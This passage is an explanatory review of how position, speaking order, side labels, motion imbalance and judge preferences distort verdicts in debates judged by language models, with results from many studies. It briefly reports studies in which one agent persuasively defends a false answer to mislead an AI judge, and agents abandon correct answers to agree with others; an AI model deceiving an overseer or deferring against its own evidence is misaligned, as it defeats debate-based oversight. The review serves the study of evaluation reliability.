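# Position and judge bias in debates run by language models: can seats, ordering and question design be separated from argument quality?

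## How an LLM-run debate evaluation works and what a verdict contains

In a debate evaluation, two large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots) argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, usually a third model or a panel of models, reads the exchange and names a winner. Debates need no answer key and, if a model judges them, no people. This is an advantage over benchmarks with a fixed list of questions, which lose their value once the questions turn up in training data, and over paying people to compare chatbot answers, which is slow and expensive. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) argues for the format on these grounds and uses it to rank nine models.

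The verdict depends on the quality of the arguments, but also on who spoke last, which side was easier to defend, whose text the judge read first and the judge's preferences. Organisers usually report it as a measure of argument quality. How much of it reflects the arguments depends on how the organiser set up the debate and on what "argument quality" means.

### One debate from start to finish

Suppose an organiser wants to compare two models, A and B. She starts with a motion, the statement or question under debate, such as "Cities should ban private cars from their centres". She can write the motion herself, take it from an existing list or have a model write it. She then assigns A to argue for the motion (PRO) and B to argue against it (CON). In evaluations built on multiple-choice questions, the two sides are candidate answers, one of which is correct.

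Some motions favour one side whoever argues it, which is called motion imbalance. Most of the 25 topics that Moniri and colleagues used were ordinary policy questions on subjects such as school uniforms and daylight saving time, but one was whether there is really a Santa Claus, where yes is the harder side to argue.

Debater A opens, B replies, A speaks again and B closes. A debater's place in this order is its seat. The seats differ because B can answer all of A's speeches, but A can't answer B's last one. Moniri and colleagues used this four-speech format. They prompted the opener to support its side "zealously" with convincing, factual and concise arguments, and the second speaker to rebut first and then add its own arguments.

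The organiser then pastes the transcript into a prompt for the judge. A side's place in that prompt is its slot. In Moniri and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4 judged the debates. It received the speeches labelled "Side 1" and "Side 2", scored each side from 1 to 10 considering seven criteria, including clarity, factuality and rebuttal, and named a winner.

A debater's seat and slot coincide in a plain transcript, but they are separate in the main experiments of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). The two debaters, Alice and Bob, write each round at the same time and see only the earlier rounds, so neither gets the last word. Neither has a better seat, but they have different slots because Alice's text still appears above Bob's in what the judge reads.

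In the invented debate, A holds the PRO side, the opening seat and the first slot. These don't have to go together, but common formats combine them because the proposer usually speaks first and the transcript keeps the order of the speeches. In Moniri and colleagues' design, "Side 1" also always speaks first and appears first in the judge's prompt.

One verdict is of little use, so the organiser runs several debates and adds up the results. Moniri and colleagues ran every topic twice for each pair of models, with the roles exchanged, because one side might be harder to argue and the judge might favour whoever went first or last. A model that won both runs won the topic, and a split counted as a draw. In *Debate Championship for LLMs*, a small tournament among five models, each pair meets only once, and each debater writes a single argument of 150 to 250 words.

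Totals of this kind rank the debaters, which is also the aim of the LLM Debate Benchmark. Other evaluations measure the judge's accuracy, to test whether a judge who hears both sides picks the true answer more often, in the hope that people or weaker models could supervise stronger ones this way. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks with known answers and counted how often the judge chose correctly. The more recent *When does debate help a weak judge?* used code and logic problems because a program can check the answers. It found that debate improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge.

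### Log-odds and the sum behind a verdict

Influences on a verdict are easier to track on a scale where they add up. Probabilities are awkward for this, because a boost that raises a 50% chance to 73% cannot raise a 90% chance by the same 23 points. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance of winning therefore has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero, and a 25% chance has log-odds of about −1.1. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, and adding another raises it to 88%.

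The Bradley–Terry model, the standard tool for turning pairwise results into a ranking, works on this scale. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, who used it to rank written arguments, give it in its basic form. Every contestant $i$ has a positive strength $\gamma_i$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}.$$

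The odds that A beats B are then $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$. If $\theta = \log\gamma$, the log-odds are $\theta_A - \theta_B$. If A leads B by one unit of $\theta$ and B leads C by one unit, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, even if A and C have never met. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

In this plain form the model has room for nothing except strength, so whatever else moved the judge ends up inside the strengths. Statisticians noticed long ago that order matters in such comparisons; *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting LLM judges, traces the addition of order effects to a paper by Davidson and Beaver from 1977. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add to the difference in strength one term for position and another for the judge's affinity with each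 contestant. A debate needs a longer list:

> log-odds that A wins = quality difference + side + seat + slot + question-writer effect + judge's taste

Each term is positive when it favours A. The side term is how much the motion's imbalance helps or hurts A. The seat term is what A gains from its place in the speaking order, and the slot term is what it gains from its place in the prompt. The question-writer effect is what A gains from who wrote or selected the motion, for instance if A proposed it. The judge's taste is what A gains from features of its text other than the argument, such as length, style or similarity to the judge's own writing (self-preference). The equation is a simplification, since the real effects may not add together. For example, having the last word may help more on a close motion than on a lopsided one.

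Suppose A has a 73% chance of winning the debate about cars, which is log-odds of 1. A might be the better debater by one unit, with every other term zero. Or B might be better by half a unit, while A gets +0.9 from an easy side, −0.3 from having to open, +0.6 from the first slot and +0.3 from the judge's taste, which also adds up to 1. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, even though a different model argues better in each. The organiser has even less to go on, because she sees only one win rather than the 73%, and one win is compatible with almost any total.

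Repeating the same debate a thousand times would reveal the combined effect of all the factors behind the verdict, but not how much each one contributed. Katoch and colleagues make this point about leaderboards in general, arguing that when a judge is systematically biased, more comparisons under the same protocol shrink the error bars without correcting the estimate.

Moniri and colleagues also had models debate themselves. When Llama-2-7b, a small open model, argued both sides, the debaters did not differ in quality, and the judge could not favor one model's writing over another's. If verdicts depended only on debating skill, they should have looked random. Instead, the same side won both runs on 24 of the 25 topics, Side 1 on 14 and Side 2 on 10. Side 1 always opened and always came first in the prompt, so a fixed advantage for seat or order would have pushed every topic in the same direction.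 The split therefore suggests that the topics themselves strongly influenced the verdicts. This test used one weak model, one judge and only two runs per topic, but it shows that a repeatable verdict need not reflect any difference in skill.

### The same bias in a ranking and in a truth test

How much harm a bias does depends on how the organiser uses the verdicts. A judge might choose A over B 73% of the time if slots did not matter, but also have a preference for the first slot worth two units of log-odds. If the prompt always lists A first, A wins 95% of its debates and looks much stronger than it is. If the organiser shuffles the slots, A wins about 61%. A still ranks above B, but the apparent gap between them falls from 1 unit of log-odds to 0.45, and with a stronger slot preference it nearly vanishes. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting rankings for order effects, gives an example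 in which a position effect of 4 is left out of the model and the judge's sensitivity to quality appears to be 0.08 when its true value is 1.

In a truth test the same arithmetic applies, with "the correct answer" in place of A. With shuffling, the judge is right 61% of the time instead of 73%. A ranking is still usable when its scale is compressed, as long as the order is right, but in a truth test those twelve percentage points are wrong answers, and asking more questions will not recover them. Always listing the correct answer first would be worse, because a judge that mostly rewarded the first slot would score 95%. According to a footnote in Kenton and colleagues, an earlier debate study by Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first in the runs that used a single order, though that study also recommended judging every question in both orders.

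An organiser who is ranking debaters wants to cancel any imbalance between the two sides of a motion, but a debate meant to find the truth relies on an imbalance in favour of the true answer. Kenton and colleagues rated each debater separately for its correct and incorrect assignments and found that every debater did better when defending the correct answer. A correction that removed the side term would also remove this advantage.

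Self-preference matters less in some truth tests than in any ranking. In their main experiments, Kenton and colleagues had one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, argue both answers, so a judge's preference for Gemini's prose would give neither answer an advantage. In a ranking, the same preference helps the favoured model family in every debate it enters.

### Three meanings of argument quality

Argument quality still needs a definition. Ocampo and colleagues adopt a scheme from argumentation theory with a logical dimension (are the premises acceptable, relevant and sufficient?), a rhetorical one (can the argument persuade its audience?) and a dialectical one (does it help to resolve the disagreement?). These are properties of a text, and an evaluation also has to specify who or what determines whether the text has them. People who speak of argument quality have at least three different answers to that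 question in mind.

One reading is that a good argument is one that persuades this judge. Moniri and colleagues accept this. They write that with a weak judge, the winner is the model that best convinces the judge that it is factual, which may not be the more factual model, and that the same is true of human voters. They still defend the measure because they think persuasiveness is what users look for in everyday conversation with a chatbot. On this reading, the judge's taste does not contaminate the verdict, and if the judge likes long speeches, writing them is part of the skill being measured.

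Competitive debating, by contrast, aims to persuade informed people in general. WSDC, the world championships for school teams, tells its judges to decide as an average, intelligent listener would, one who follows current affairs and keeps specialist knowledge out of the decision. Monash Debaters' *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges* describes much the same ideal in university debating, and tests whether real panels meet it by comparing their decisions with those of educated people with no experience of competitive debate. Even human judges need guidance to meet this ideal. The judging manual of the university championships, WUDC (2023), warns that without a written statement of shared norms, judges fall back on personal intuition and local habit.

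LLM judges only partly agree with humans. Ocampo and colleagues asked 12 open models to repeat 13,952 human comparisons of arguments, and the best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since only one crowd worker labelled each pair. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) is less exposed to this problem because it compared 23 models with many human raters on more than 600 debate speeches, and it still found systematic differences. Verdicts also depend on which qualities a judge rewards. In *This House Debates AI*, human raters scored 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and experienced human debaters. They generally rated the model higher on clarity, confidence and formality but level with the humans on convincingness and evidence. A judge that gave more weight to clarity, confidence and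 formality than those raters did would place the model higher.

Under the third meaning of quality, the better argument is the one that leads the judge to the correct answer. A judge can also be persuaded of a false answer, and *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. One agent defends a correct answer, another persuasively defends a false one, and the score is how often an LLM judge chooses the false answer, weighted by the judge's stated confidence. Among human listeners, the evidence on whether truth helps is mixed. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for true claims, while LLM persuaders did not. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect in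 its title, but also that models defending the opposite stance can produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments.

The organiser's choice among these meanings determines what she has to separate from quality. If quality means success with this judge, the judge's taste is part of quality, and she only needs to separate out the effects of side, seat, slot and question writer. If it means success with informed people, taste becomes an error that she cannot measure without human verdicts. If it means truth, she needs questions with known answers, and part of the side effect becomes what she wants to measure. Statistical correction cannot settle which meaning to use. Katoch and colleagues concede that it is a separate question whether their own model's corrected strengths track the quality anyone had in mind, and that nobody has yet answered it at scale for LLM judges.

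## The order in the judge's prompt and the names given to the sides

A debater doesn't argue better because the judge's prompt lists it second or calls it "B", however argument quality is defined. The effects of order and names are also the easiest to isolate, because an organiser can keep every word of the debate the same, change only how the prompt presents it, and ask the same judge again.

### What a slot swap measures

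In a slot swap, the judge reads the same material twice, once with A's side listed first and once with B's. The verdict depended on the debater if the same debater wins both times, and on the slot if the side in the same slot, first or second, wins both times.

Suppose A has an advantage of 0.5 units of log-odds from everything except its slot, and the first slot is worth 1 unit to whichever side holds it. A's log-odds of winning are then 1.5 in the first slot (an 82% chance) and −0.5 in the second (38%). The average of the two is A's advantage without the slot effect, 0.5, and half the difference is the slot effect, 1. If A's advantage were 3 units, its chances would be 98% and 88%, and most swaps of the slots would not change the verdict. Swaps therefore change the verdict more often in close contests, so the flip rate depends on the mix of contests as well as on the judge.

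Swapping the order of two texts is simple when neither refers to the other, as with two chatbot answers. It is harder in a debate with replies, because printing the second speech first puts a reply before the speech it answers. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, had four models rank the arguments in a debate by strength, and the rankings got worse when the flow of the discussion was disrupted. For such debates, the organiser can safely change only the text around the transcript, such as the order in which the instruction names the two sides. Having the debaters speak in a different order is a separate experiment because it changes what the later speakers say, as *When Order Matters* (2026) points out.

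### Three measures from pairs of answers

Most measurements of slot bias come from tests in which a judge compares two chatbot answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 LLM judges on two benchmarks, MTBench (chat questions) and DevBench (software development). In the pairwise tests, each judge compared a model's answer with a fixed baseline answer. The study describes the judges with three numbers.

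Repetition stability measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are when the same prompt is sent several times. It is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict for each prompt, averaged over prompts. For example, verdicts of A, A and B on one prompt give a share of two thirds. A judge whose verdict never varies between runs of the same prompt scores 1.

Position consistency is the share of slot swaps in which the same answer wins in both orders.

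Preference fairness measures the direction of the inconsistency, from −1 (every pair flips toward the first slot) to 1 (every pair flips toward the second). For two answers, the published formula reduces to the share of all pairs that flip toward the second slot minus the share that flip toward the first. If 80 pairs in 100 are consistent, 15 flip toward the second slot and 5 flip toward the first, the score is 0.1. A score of zero can mean that the judge never flips, or that it flips often but equally in both directions, so the score is of little use without position consistency.

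On the chat questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest position consistency, 0.82, but swapping the order still changed the winner 18 times out of 100. Claude 3 Haiku did far worse on DevBench, with a consistency of 0.23. Its fairness score of 0.75 means that when a swap changed the winner, it had nearly always picked whichever answer came second.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality, and that prompt length hardly mattered. We would expect the first finding from the log-odds arithmetic, but it is partly a result of how they measure quality. They infer the quality gap from the judges' own win rates and count every inconsistent pair as a tie, so frequent flips automatically make the measured gap smaller.

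### The judge's disagreement with itself

LLM output usually involves some randomness, so a judge's verdict can change even when the prompt doesn't. A flip rate of 18% would mean very little if the verdict also changed in 18% of reruns of the same prompt. Shi and colleagues therefore treat repetition stability as a precondition for interpreting the other two numbers.

GPT-4's repetition stability on the chat questions was 0.97 over three runs. This means one of the three verdicts differed on about 9% of prompts, so two runs picked at random would disagree on about 6%. The 18% disagreement after a swap is three times as high. The comparison is rough because the reruns covered only a sample of the questions, but noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

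Newer judges also give inconsistent verdicts when a comparison is repeated. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges each compared the same pairs of answers to 80 prompts ten times in each order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten identical verdicts on only 76% to 82% of the items, depending on the order, and its flip rate per item was 6% to 8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave ten identical verdicts on 92.5% of the items, and its flip rate was about 3%. If swapping the slots changed 5% of verdicts, that would be within Gemini's normal variation but probably a real effect for Claude.

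However, high repeatability doesn't show that a judge is fair. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest agreement of the judges tested, at 0.992, but also one of the largest position biases.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four judges. These predicted which verdicts would change after a swap better than a baseline without the activations, so the flips are not random across pairs. But a judge with no preference for a slot would also flip predictably if it was undecided about close pairs. Only a comparison with reruns can separate indecision from a slot preference.

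### Slot, label and closing side in debates between people

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, used actual debates to test how presentation affects judgments. Their main judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the effect sizes are out of date, but the design is still a good example to follow. The debates came from debate.org, a site where people argued PRO and CON in turns and the audience voted on who had made the more convincing arguments. Liu and colleagues kept debates of three to five rounds with a winning margin of more than two votes.

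In this collection, a preference for the closing side, for CON, or for whatever label CON carries raises a judge's score. CON closed about 78% of the debates and won between 55% and 63% of them, depending on the number of rounds. A rule that always picks the last speaker as the winner is right 67.5% of the time. LLaMA2-70B, an open model, scored 65.7%, and that accuracy alone doesn't show whether it weighed the arguments or used something like that rule.

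For the bias tests, Liu and colleagues therefore drew a balanced set of 1,300 debates, with equal numbers in four groups: PRO opened and won, PRO opened and lost, CON opened and won, and CON opened and lost. Each side wins half the time, and who closed is unrelated to who won. A judge that agreed with the audience would split its verdicts evenly in every condition, so any imbalance must come from a difference between the judge and the audience. However, the set is balanced on audience votes rather than argument quality. If the voters favored the last speaker, closers who lost must have argued clearly worse, and an unbiased judge would lean slightly toward the openers.

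In the slot test, a side's slot was its label's position in the instruction to answer with one of two labels. This instruction followed the transcript, which stayed in its original order. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave CON more verdicts when its label came second than when it came first, with all four pairs of labels. Compared with naming the sides in random order, always naming CON second with A/B labels switched 86 of GPT-3.5's verdicts from PRO to CON and 25 from CON to PRO. For GPT-4, it switched 54 to CON and 6 to PRO.

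To test the effect of labels, Liu and colleagues shuffled the slots and swapped the names. GPT-3.5 was biased towards "B" over "A", with 178 debates going to CON only when it was named B and 59 only when it was named A. With "1" and "−1" as names, the counts were 556 to 33 in favour of "−1", so the names alone changed the winner in almost half of the debates. GPT-4 had the same biases, with smaller counts (36 to 4 and 166 to 11). The letters M and N, which are also adjacent in the alphabet but rarely stand for first and second, produced little bias in GPT-3.5, which suggests that the everyday use of A and B to mean first and second causes the bias.

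When Liu and colleagues swapped the names "Pro" and "Con" between the two sides, GPT-4 answered "Con" both before and after the swap in 581 debates and "Pro" both times in only 6. This result is hard to interpret because, as they caution, a debater called "Con" who argues for the motion may just confuse the judge.

The most extreme figures come from a small follow-up with GPT-4 on 52 debates from the Intelligence Squared (IQ2) series. These were balanced in the same way, so CON should have won half of them.

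| Label for CON | CON named second | CON named first |
|---|---|---|
| B | 94% | 35% |
| A | 35% | 4% |

The speeches are the same in all of these cells. Moving CON from first to second place shifts the log-odds by 3.4 units when CON is labelled B and by 2.6 when it is labelled A, and changing its label from A to B shifts them by just as much. The two effects are roughly additive, as the equation in the first section assumes, and they cancel when they oppose each other. GPT-4's slot effect was far smaller on debate.org. Length could explain the difference, since the IQ2 transcripts average about 17,600 words and the debate.org ones about 1,600. But Liu and colleagues also needed a version of GPT-4 with a longer input limit for the IQ2 transcripts, so the model may have differed too.

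They also counted verdicts by which side closed the debate, always naming PRO first. With A/B labels, GPT-3.5 gave 389 verdicts to PRO and 253 to CON when PRO closed, and 215 to PRO and 427 to CON when CON closed. PRO's share fell from 61% to 33%, a log-odds difference of 1.1. The preference for "−1" partly hid this effect. With those labels, CON won most debates even when PRO closed, 409 to 238, and its lead grew to 575 to 70 when CON closed. GPT-4 also favoured the side that closed, but less strongly. With A/B labels, PRO's share was 55% when it closed and 45% when CON did.

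Unlike the slot and label tests, this one compares different debates, so the side that spoke last may have deserved to win because it answered everything. Balancing by the audience's votes addresses this objection only to the extent that the audience gave proper credit for a good last speech.

Finally, Liu and colleagues shuffled slots and labels together, so that neither could favour a side on average. GPT-3.5 still leaned toward PRO, which they suggest reflects a tendency to agree with the motion, something like confirmation bias. GPT-4 leaned toward CON. Lopsided motions are unlikely to explain these leans, because each side wins half the votes in the set. However, the leans are measured relative to the voters of debate.org, who may have favoured one side themselves.

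These biases are hard to detect from a judge's accuracy. On 75 debates that two of the researchers also judged, GPT-4 agreed with the audience 84% of the time, while the two people agreed with it 77% and 79% of the time. Labels did affect accuracy on the original, unbalanced data, where GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 72% with 1/−1 to 82% with A/B. Asking GPT-3.5 for an analysis before the verdict didn't seem to remove the bias. In a pilot test, it raised the number of PRO verdicts even more than shuffling the slots did, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it added a second bias that happened to oppose the first.

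### Order and labels in Debate-to-Detect

A later system was much steadier. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), GPT-4o agents debated whether a news item was real or fake. Five judge agents assessed factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics, one criterion per agent, and each split 7 points between the sides. The total of 35 is odd, so a tie is impossible.

Two tests used a set of 100 fake and 100 real items. In the first, the Negative side opened instead of the Affirmative. The verdict changed on 7 fake and 5 real items, and the score moved by at most 5 points on each. Among the 188 items whose verdict didn't change, the score moved by at most 5 points on 183 and at most 10 on the rest. In the second test, the prompts called the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic" instead of "Affirmative" and "Negative", and 9 of the 200 verdicts changed, again with score shifts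 of at most 5 points.

Han and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to order and wording. The low flip rates of 6% and 4.5% make a large bias of either kind unlikely, but they can't rule out bias altogether, because the paper gives no rate for unchanged reruns. The first test also changed who opened, which meant holding a new debate rather than swapping the slots of existing speeches. The debaters' settings allowed a good deal of randomness, so some of the 12 changes may come from the new speeches. The labels "Supporter" and "Skeptic" still tell the judge who is for and who is against, so this label change is milder than swapping A and B.

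*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) provides a rough benchmark for changes of this size. A Qwen3.5 judge labelled the same conversations twice under differently worded instructions and gave the same label in 275 of 299 cases (92%). The other 24 labels changed in no clear direction.

### Slot bias in judges of 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a slot swap on debates with recent judge models is a legal experiment by Suttle and Lillis (2026), *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed and had models write arguments for each party. The arguments did not reply to each other, so swapping their order left the content intact. The judge models had to decide the case, which is a slightly different task from naming the better debater. Suttle and Lillis used arguments from GPT-4o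 and GPT-5.1, their most unequal pair of advocates, for the order test, so swapping the order would probably have changed more verdicts in closer contests.

Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1 and 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on how much reasoning each model was allowed. With the small models, it changed the winner in 22% to 58% of trials.

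Suttle and Lillis argue that in almost all cases these reversals exceed the judges' ordinary instability. Their baseline is the share of runs in which a judge gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments. That share was 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget. But a judge with that share disagrees with itself on 8% to 15% of pairs of runs, so a reversal rate of 11% may be entirely noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows at most 6% disagreement, well below its 18% reversal rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because two good opposing arguments could make a judge less consistent than it is without them.

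GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did worst, reversing 58% of its results while choosing the first-listed party 51% of the time. A judge choosing at random would reverse half. GPT-5-nano's problem seems to be an inability to tell the arguments apart more than a preference for one position.

Stronger judges did better here. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) similarly found that stronger judges in two model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax, had less position bias, but still some. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order of two chatbot answers changed 25% of verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for the small Qwen3 4B and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B.

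Even strong judges can be swayed by order, though. In a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) announced in April, judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same story. Among pairs where a model named a winner both times, the median model changed its pick in 45% when the order was swapped, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%, the most of any model. The quality difference is close to zero by design, so even a small slot preference can decide the verdict, and the rates are weak evidence about ordinary debates. They may be more relevant to debates between two evenly matched frontier models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. Their average swap error was 31%, and the best judge's was 24%.

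The direction of the bias is less predictable than its size. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that most LLM judges favoured the first position, but a year later Liu and colleagues found the opposite in both GPT models. In Suttle and Lillis's table, seven of the 20 judge set-ups lean significantly, five toward the second party and two toward the first. (Their text counts an eighth, Gemini 3 Pro, as leaning toward the first party, but the table shows its successor as almost exactly even.) *DIAL* also fits position effects in both directions to its judges.

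*BayesJudge* (2026) compares three judges on pairs of summaries, with each pair shown in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times on 794 pairs and the first slot both times on one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned to the second slot, 273 to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its preferred summary on far fewer pairs and had only a mild lean, 68 to 38.

Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned to the second party in the legal experiment as well, but only mildly, choosing it 59% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, even the direction of the lean varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer shown to it won on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, and the count is evidence of bias only if the better answers were spread evenly over the two slots. But Shi and colleagues saw similar reversals under a full swap. GPT-4 leaned very slightly to the second slot on chat questions and clearly to the first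 on software tasks. An organiser therefore can't use a correction based on someone else's measurements, even for the same judge, and has to run the swap on her own debates.

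## Speaking first and speaking last

A slot swap keeps the text of the debate the same, but changing a debater's seat changes the speeches, because only the debater who speaks second has a speech to answer. Those changes may affect the verdict.

### How a seat affects the verdict

A seat affects the verdict partly through what the debaters can say. In the invented debate about private cars, A speaks first and can make the debate about clean air. B then has to argue on those terms or use part of its speech to change the subject to, say, people who can't walk far. But B hears A's case before presenting its own, and A can't respond if B makes a weak claim in its closing speech.

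A seat can also affect how much weight the judge gives a speech, even if the words are the same. The judge may form a view early and interpret later speeches to fit it, or may give the last speech the most weight because it is the most recent. When the prompt presents the speeches in speaking order, this difference in weight is a slot effect in which each slot holds a whole speech.

An organiser can reduce a weighing effect by choosing a better judge, but that won't remove a content effect. It may even increase it, since a careful judge will notice that B answered all of A's points while some of B's went unanswered.

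### Reordering, rerunning and speaking at the same time

Printing finished speeches in a different order isolates the weighing effect, as long as the speeches don't refer to each other. Rebuttals refer back to earlier speeches, so they interfere with this method, as they do with slot swaps. In *When Order Matters*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took viewpoints that several agents had written independently and varied the order in which the agents read them before updating their answers. Later viewpoints had more influence on the outcome.

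Rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed avoids this problem, but it measures the content and weighing effects together. Suppose opening lowers a debater's log-odds of winning by 0.6 through content, while the judge's lean toward early speeches raises them by 0.4. The reruns would show a disadvantage of only 0.2, and the organiser might conclude that seats hardly matter. If she then switched to a judge without the lean, the disadvantage would triple to 0.6, even with the same debaters and format.

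The 12 changed verdicts in Debate-to-Detect's reversal test are hard to interpret, partly because a rerun also produces new speeches and partly because Han and colleagues don't say which side each change favoured. Six changes might have favoured the opener and six the closer, or all 12 might have favoured the closer.

In a third design, the debaters speak simultaneously. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for models that debate a question and revise their answers. Each model answers independently, the program adds all the answers to the prompt, and each model then replies to the same history. Kenton and colleagues used the same kind of round in their judged debates to give the debaters equal seats.

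The order in which debaters read the replies can still matter. Pham and colleagues normally showed each debater its opponent's last reply followed by its own, and they also tested the reverse order. Their debaters were copies of the same model, LLaMA2-70B, run at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). Reversing the order made almost no difference when the temperatures were similar, but it could change accuracy significantly when they were dissimilar. The model is old, but an organiser who runs debates between different models can't assume that this order is harmless.

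With simultaneous rounds, the organiser can run a proper slot swap at the judging stage, even though the debate includes rebuttals. Because the speeches in a round answer only earlier rounds, she can print Bob's speech before Alice's in every round without putting a reply ahead of what it answers. But the format also changes the debate, since every reply comes a round late and the final speeches on both sides go unanswered.

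### The first speaker in a group that votes

*When Order Matters*, by Xu, Hooi and Qiao, contains the largest test of speaking order among these studies, a rerun experiment. The debates have no judge. Three agents take turns discussing a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers becomes the group's answer. No agent has to defend an assigned side, so each can change its answer.

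Xu, Hooi and Qiao ran debates between three agents, two of them copies of a weaker model and the third a stronger model. One team, for example, had two copies of GPT-4o mini and one of Gemini 3 Flash. They ran ten such teams on 798 questions from four benchmarks, once with the strong agent speaking first in every round and once with it speaking last, for a total of almost 16,000 debates.

The study measured influence by asking each model for its answer before any discussion. If the strong and weak models disagreed and the group ended with one of their two answers, the side that started with that answer counted as the winner. About 45% of the questions met both conditions. The strong model's influence is its share of these wins.

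| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Group accuracy, strong agent first | Group accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
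| Average | 80% | 59% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

In all 40 pairings of a model combination with a benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last, but the size of the effect varied greatly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash debated two copies of the smaller Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA, its influence was 80% when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. When Mistral Small was the weak model and the subject was algebra, the order made no practical difference. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 of the 40 pairings, lower in eight and equal in two.

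One reason for the first speaker's advantage is that later speakers drop their own answers and agree with earlier ones. In an example from Xu, Hooi and Qiao, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked on its own what determines the standard profile dimensions of a key (the machine part), and it correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of the weaker Flash-Lite spoke first and chose the thickness of the key, and Gemini 2.5 Flash immediately agreed without mentioning its own answer. When the researchers told it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong evidence, it defended the right answer, and both Flash-Lite agents switched to that answer in the next round.

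On average, the same instruction also raised the influence of a strong agent speaking last from 59% to 68%, recovering nearly half of what the agent had lost by not speaking first, and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling the strong agent to accommodate the others and seek compromise lowered its influence by 11 points and accuracy by 5 points.

The voting rule probably also contributes. An agent that opens each round gives four speeches before the other two state their final answers. An agent that closes each round gives only three before then, and its fourth can't persuade the others because they have already voted.

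The design also mixes the effect of order with the effect of being outnumbered. The two weak agents always speak one after the other, and since they are copies of one model, they will usually agree. A strong agent that speaks last therefore faces a majority before it has said anything. Xu, Hooi and Qiao did not test a strong agent speaking between the two weak ones, or a debate between only two agents, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point difference would remain in a debate between two models.

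Speaking first instead of last raised the strong agent's influence by about one unit of log-odds. Xu, Hooi and Qiao found that the effect in percentage points was smaller when the strong model was further ahead of the weak one. If the gap in the models' solo accuracy was 10 points above average, the expected effect of order fell from 21 points to about 17. A constant shift of one unit of log-odds would produce nearly the same decline, because the same shift changes a percentage less when that percentage is already high. These results are roughly compatible with an order effect that simply adds to the difference in strength, as in the equation in the first section.

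The order mattered much less for accuracy than for influence. It changed the winning side on roughly 9% of all questions. On their own, the strong models were right 62% of the time and the weak ones 41%, so if those 9% had been typical disagreements, accuracy should have changed by about 4 points. It changed by 2.3 points, perhaps because the strong agents gave way more readily when their own answer was doubtful. The order would still badly distort a ranking of the agents by influence. Even with the strong agent last, the group was more accurate than the strong model alone.

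### An opening advantage that fades

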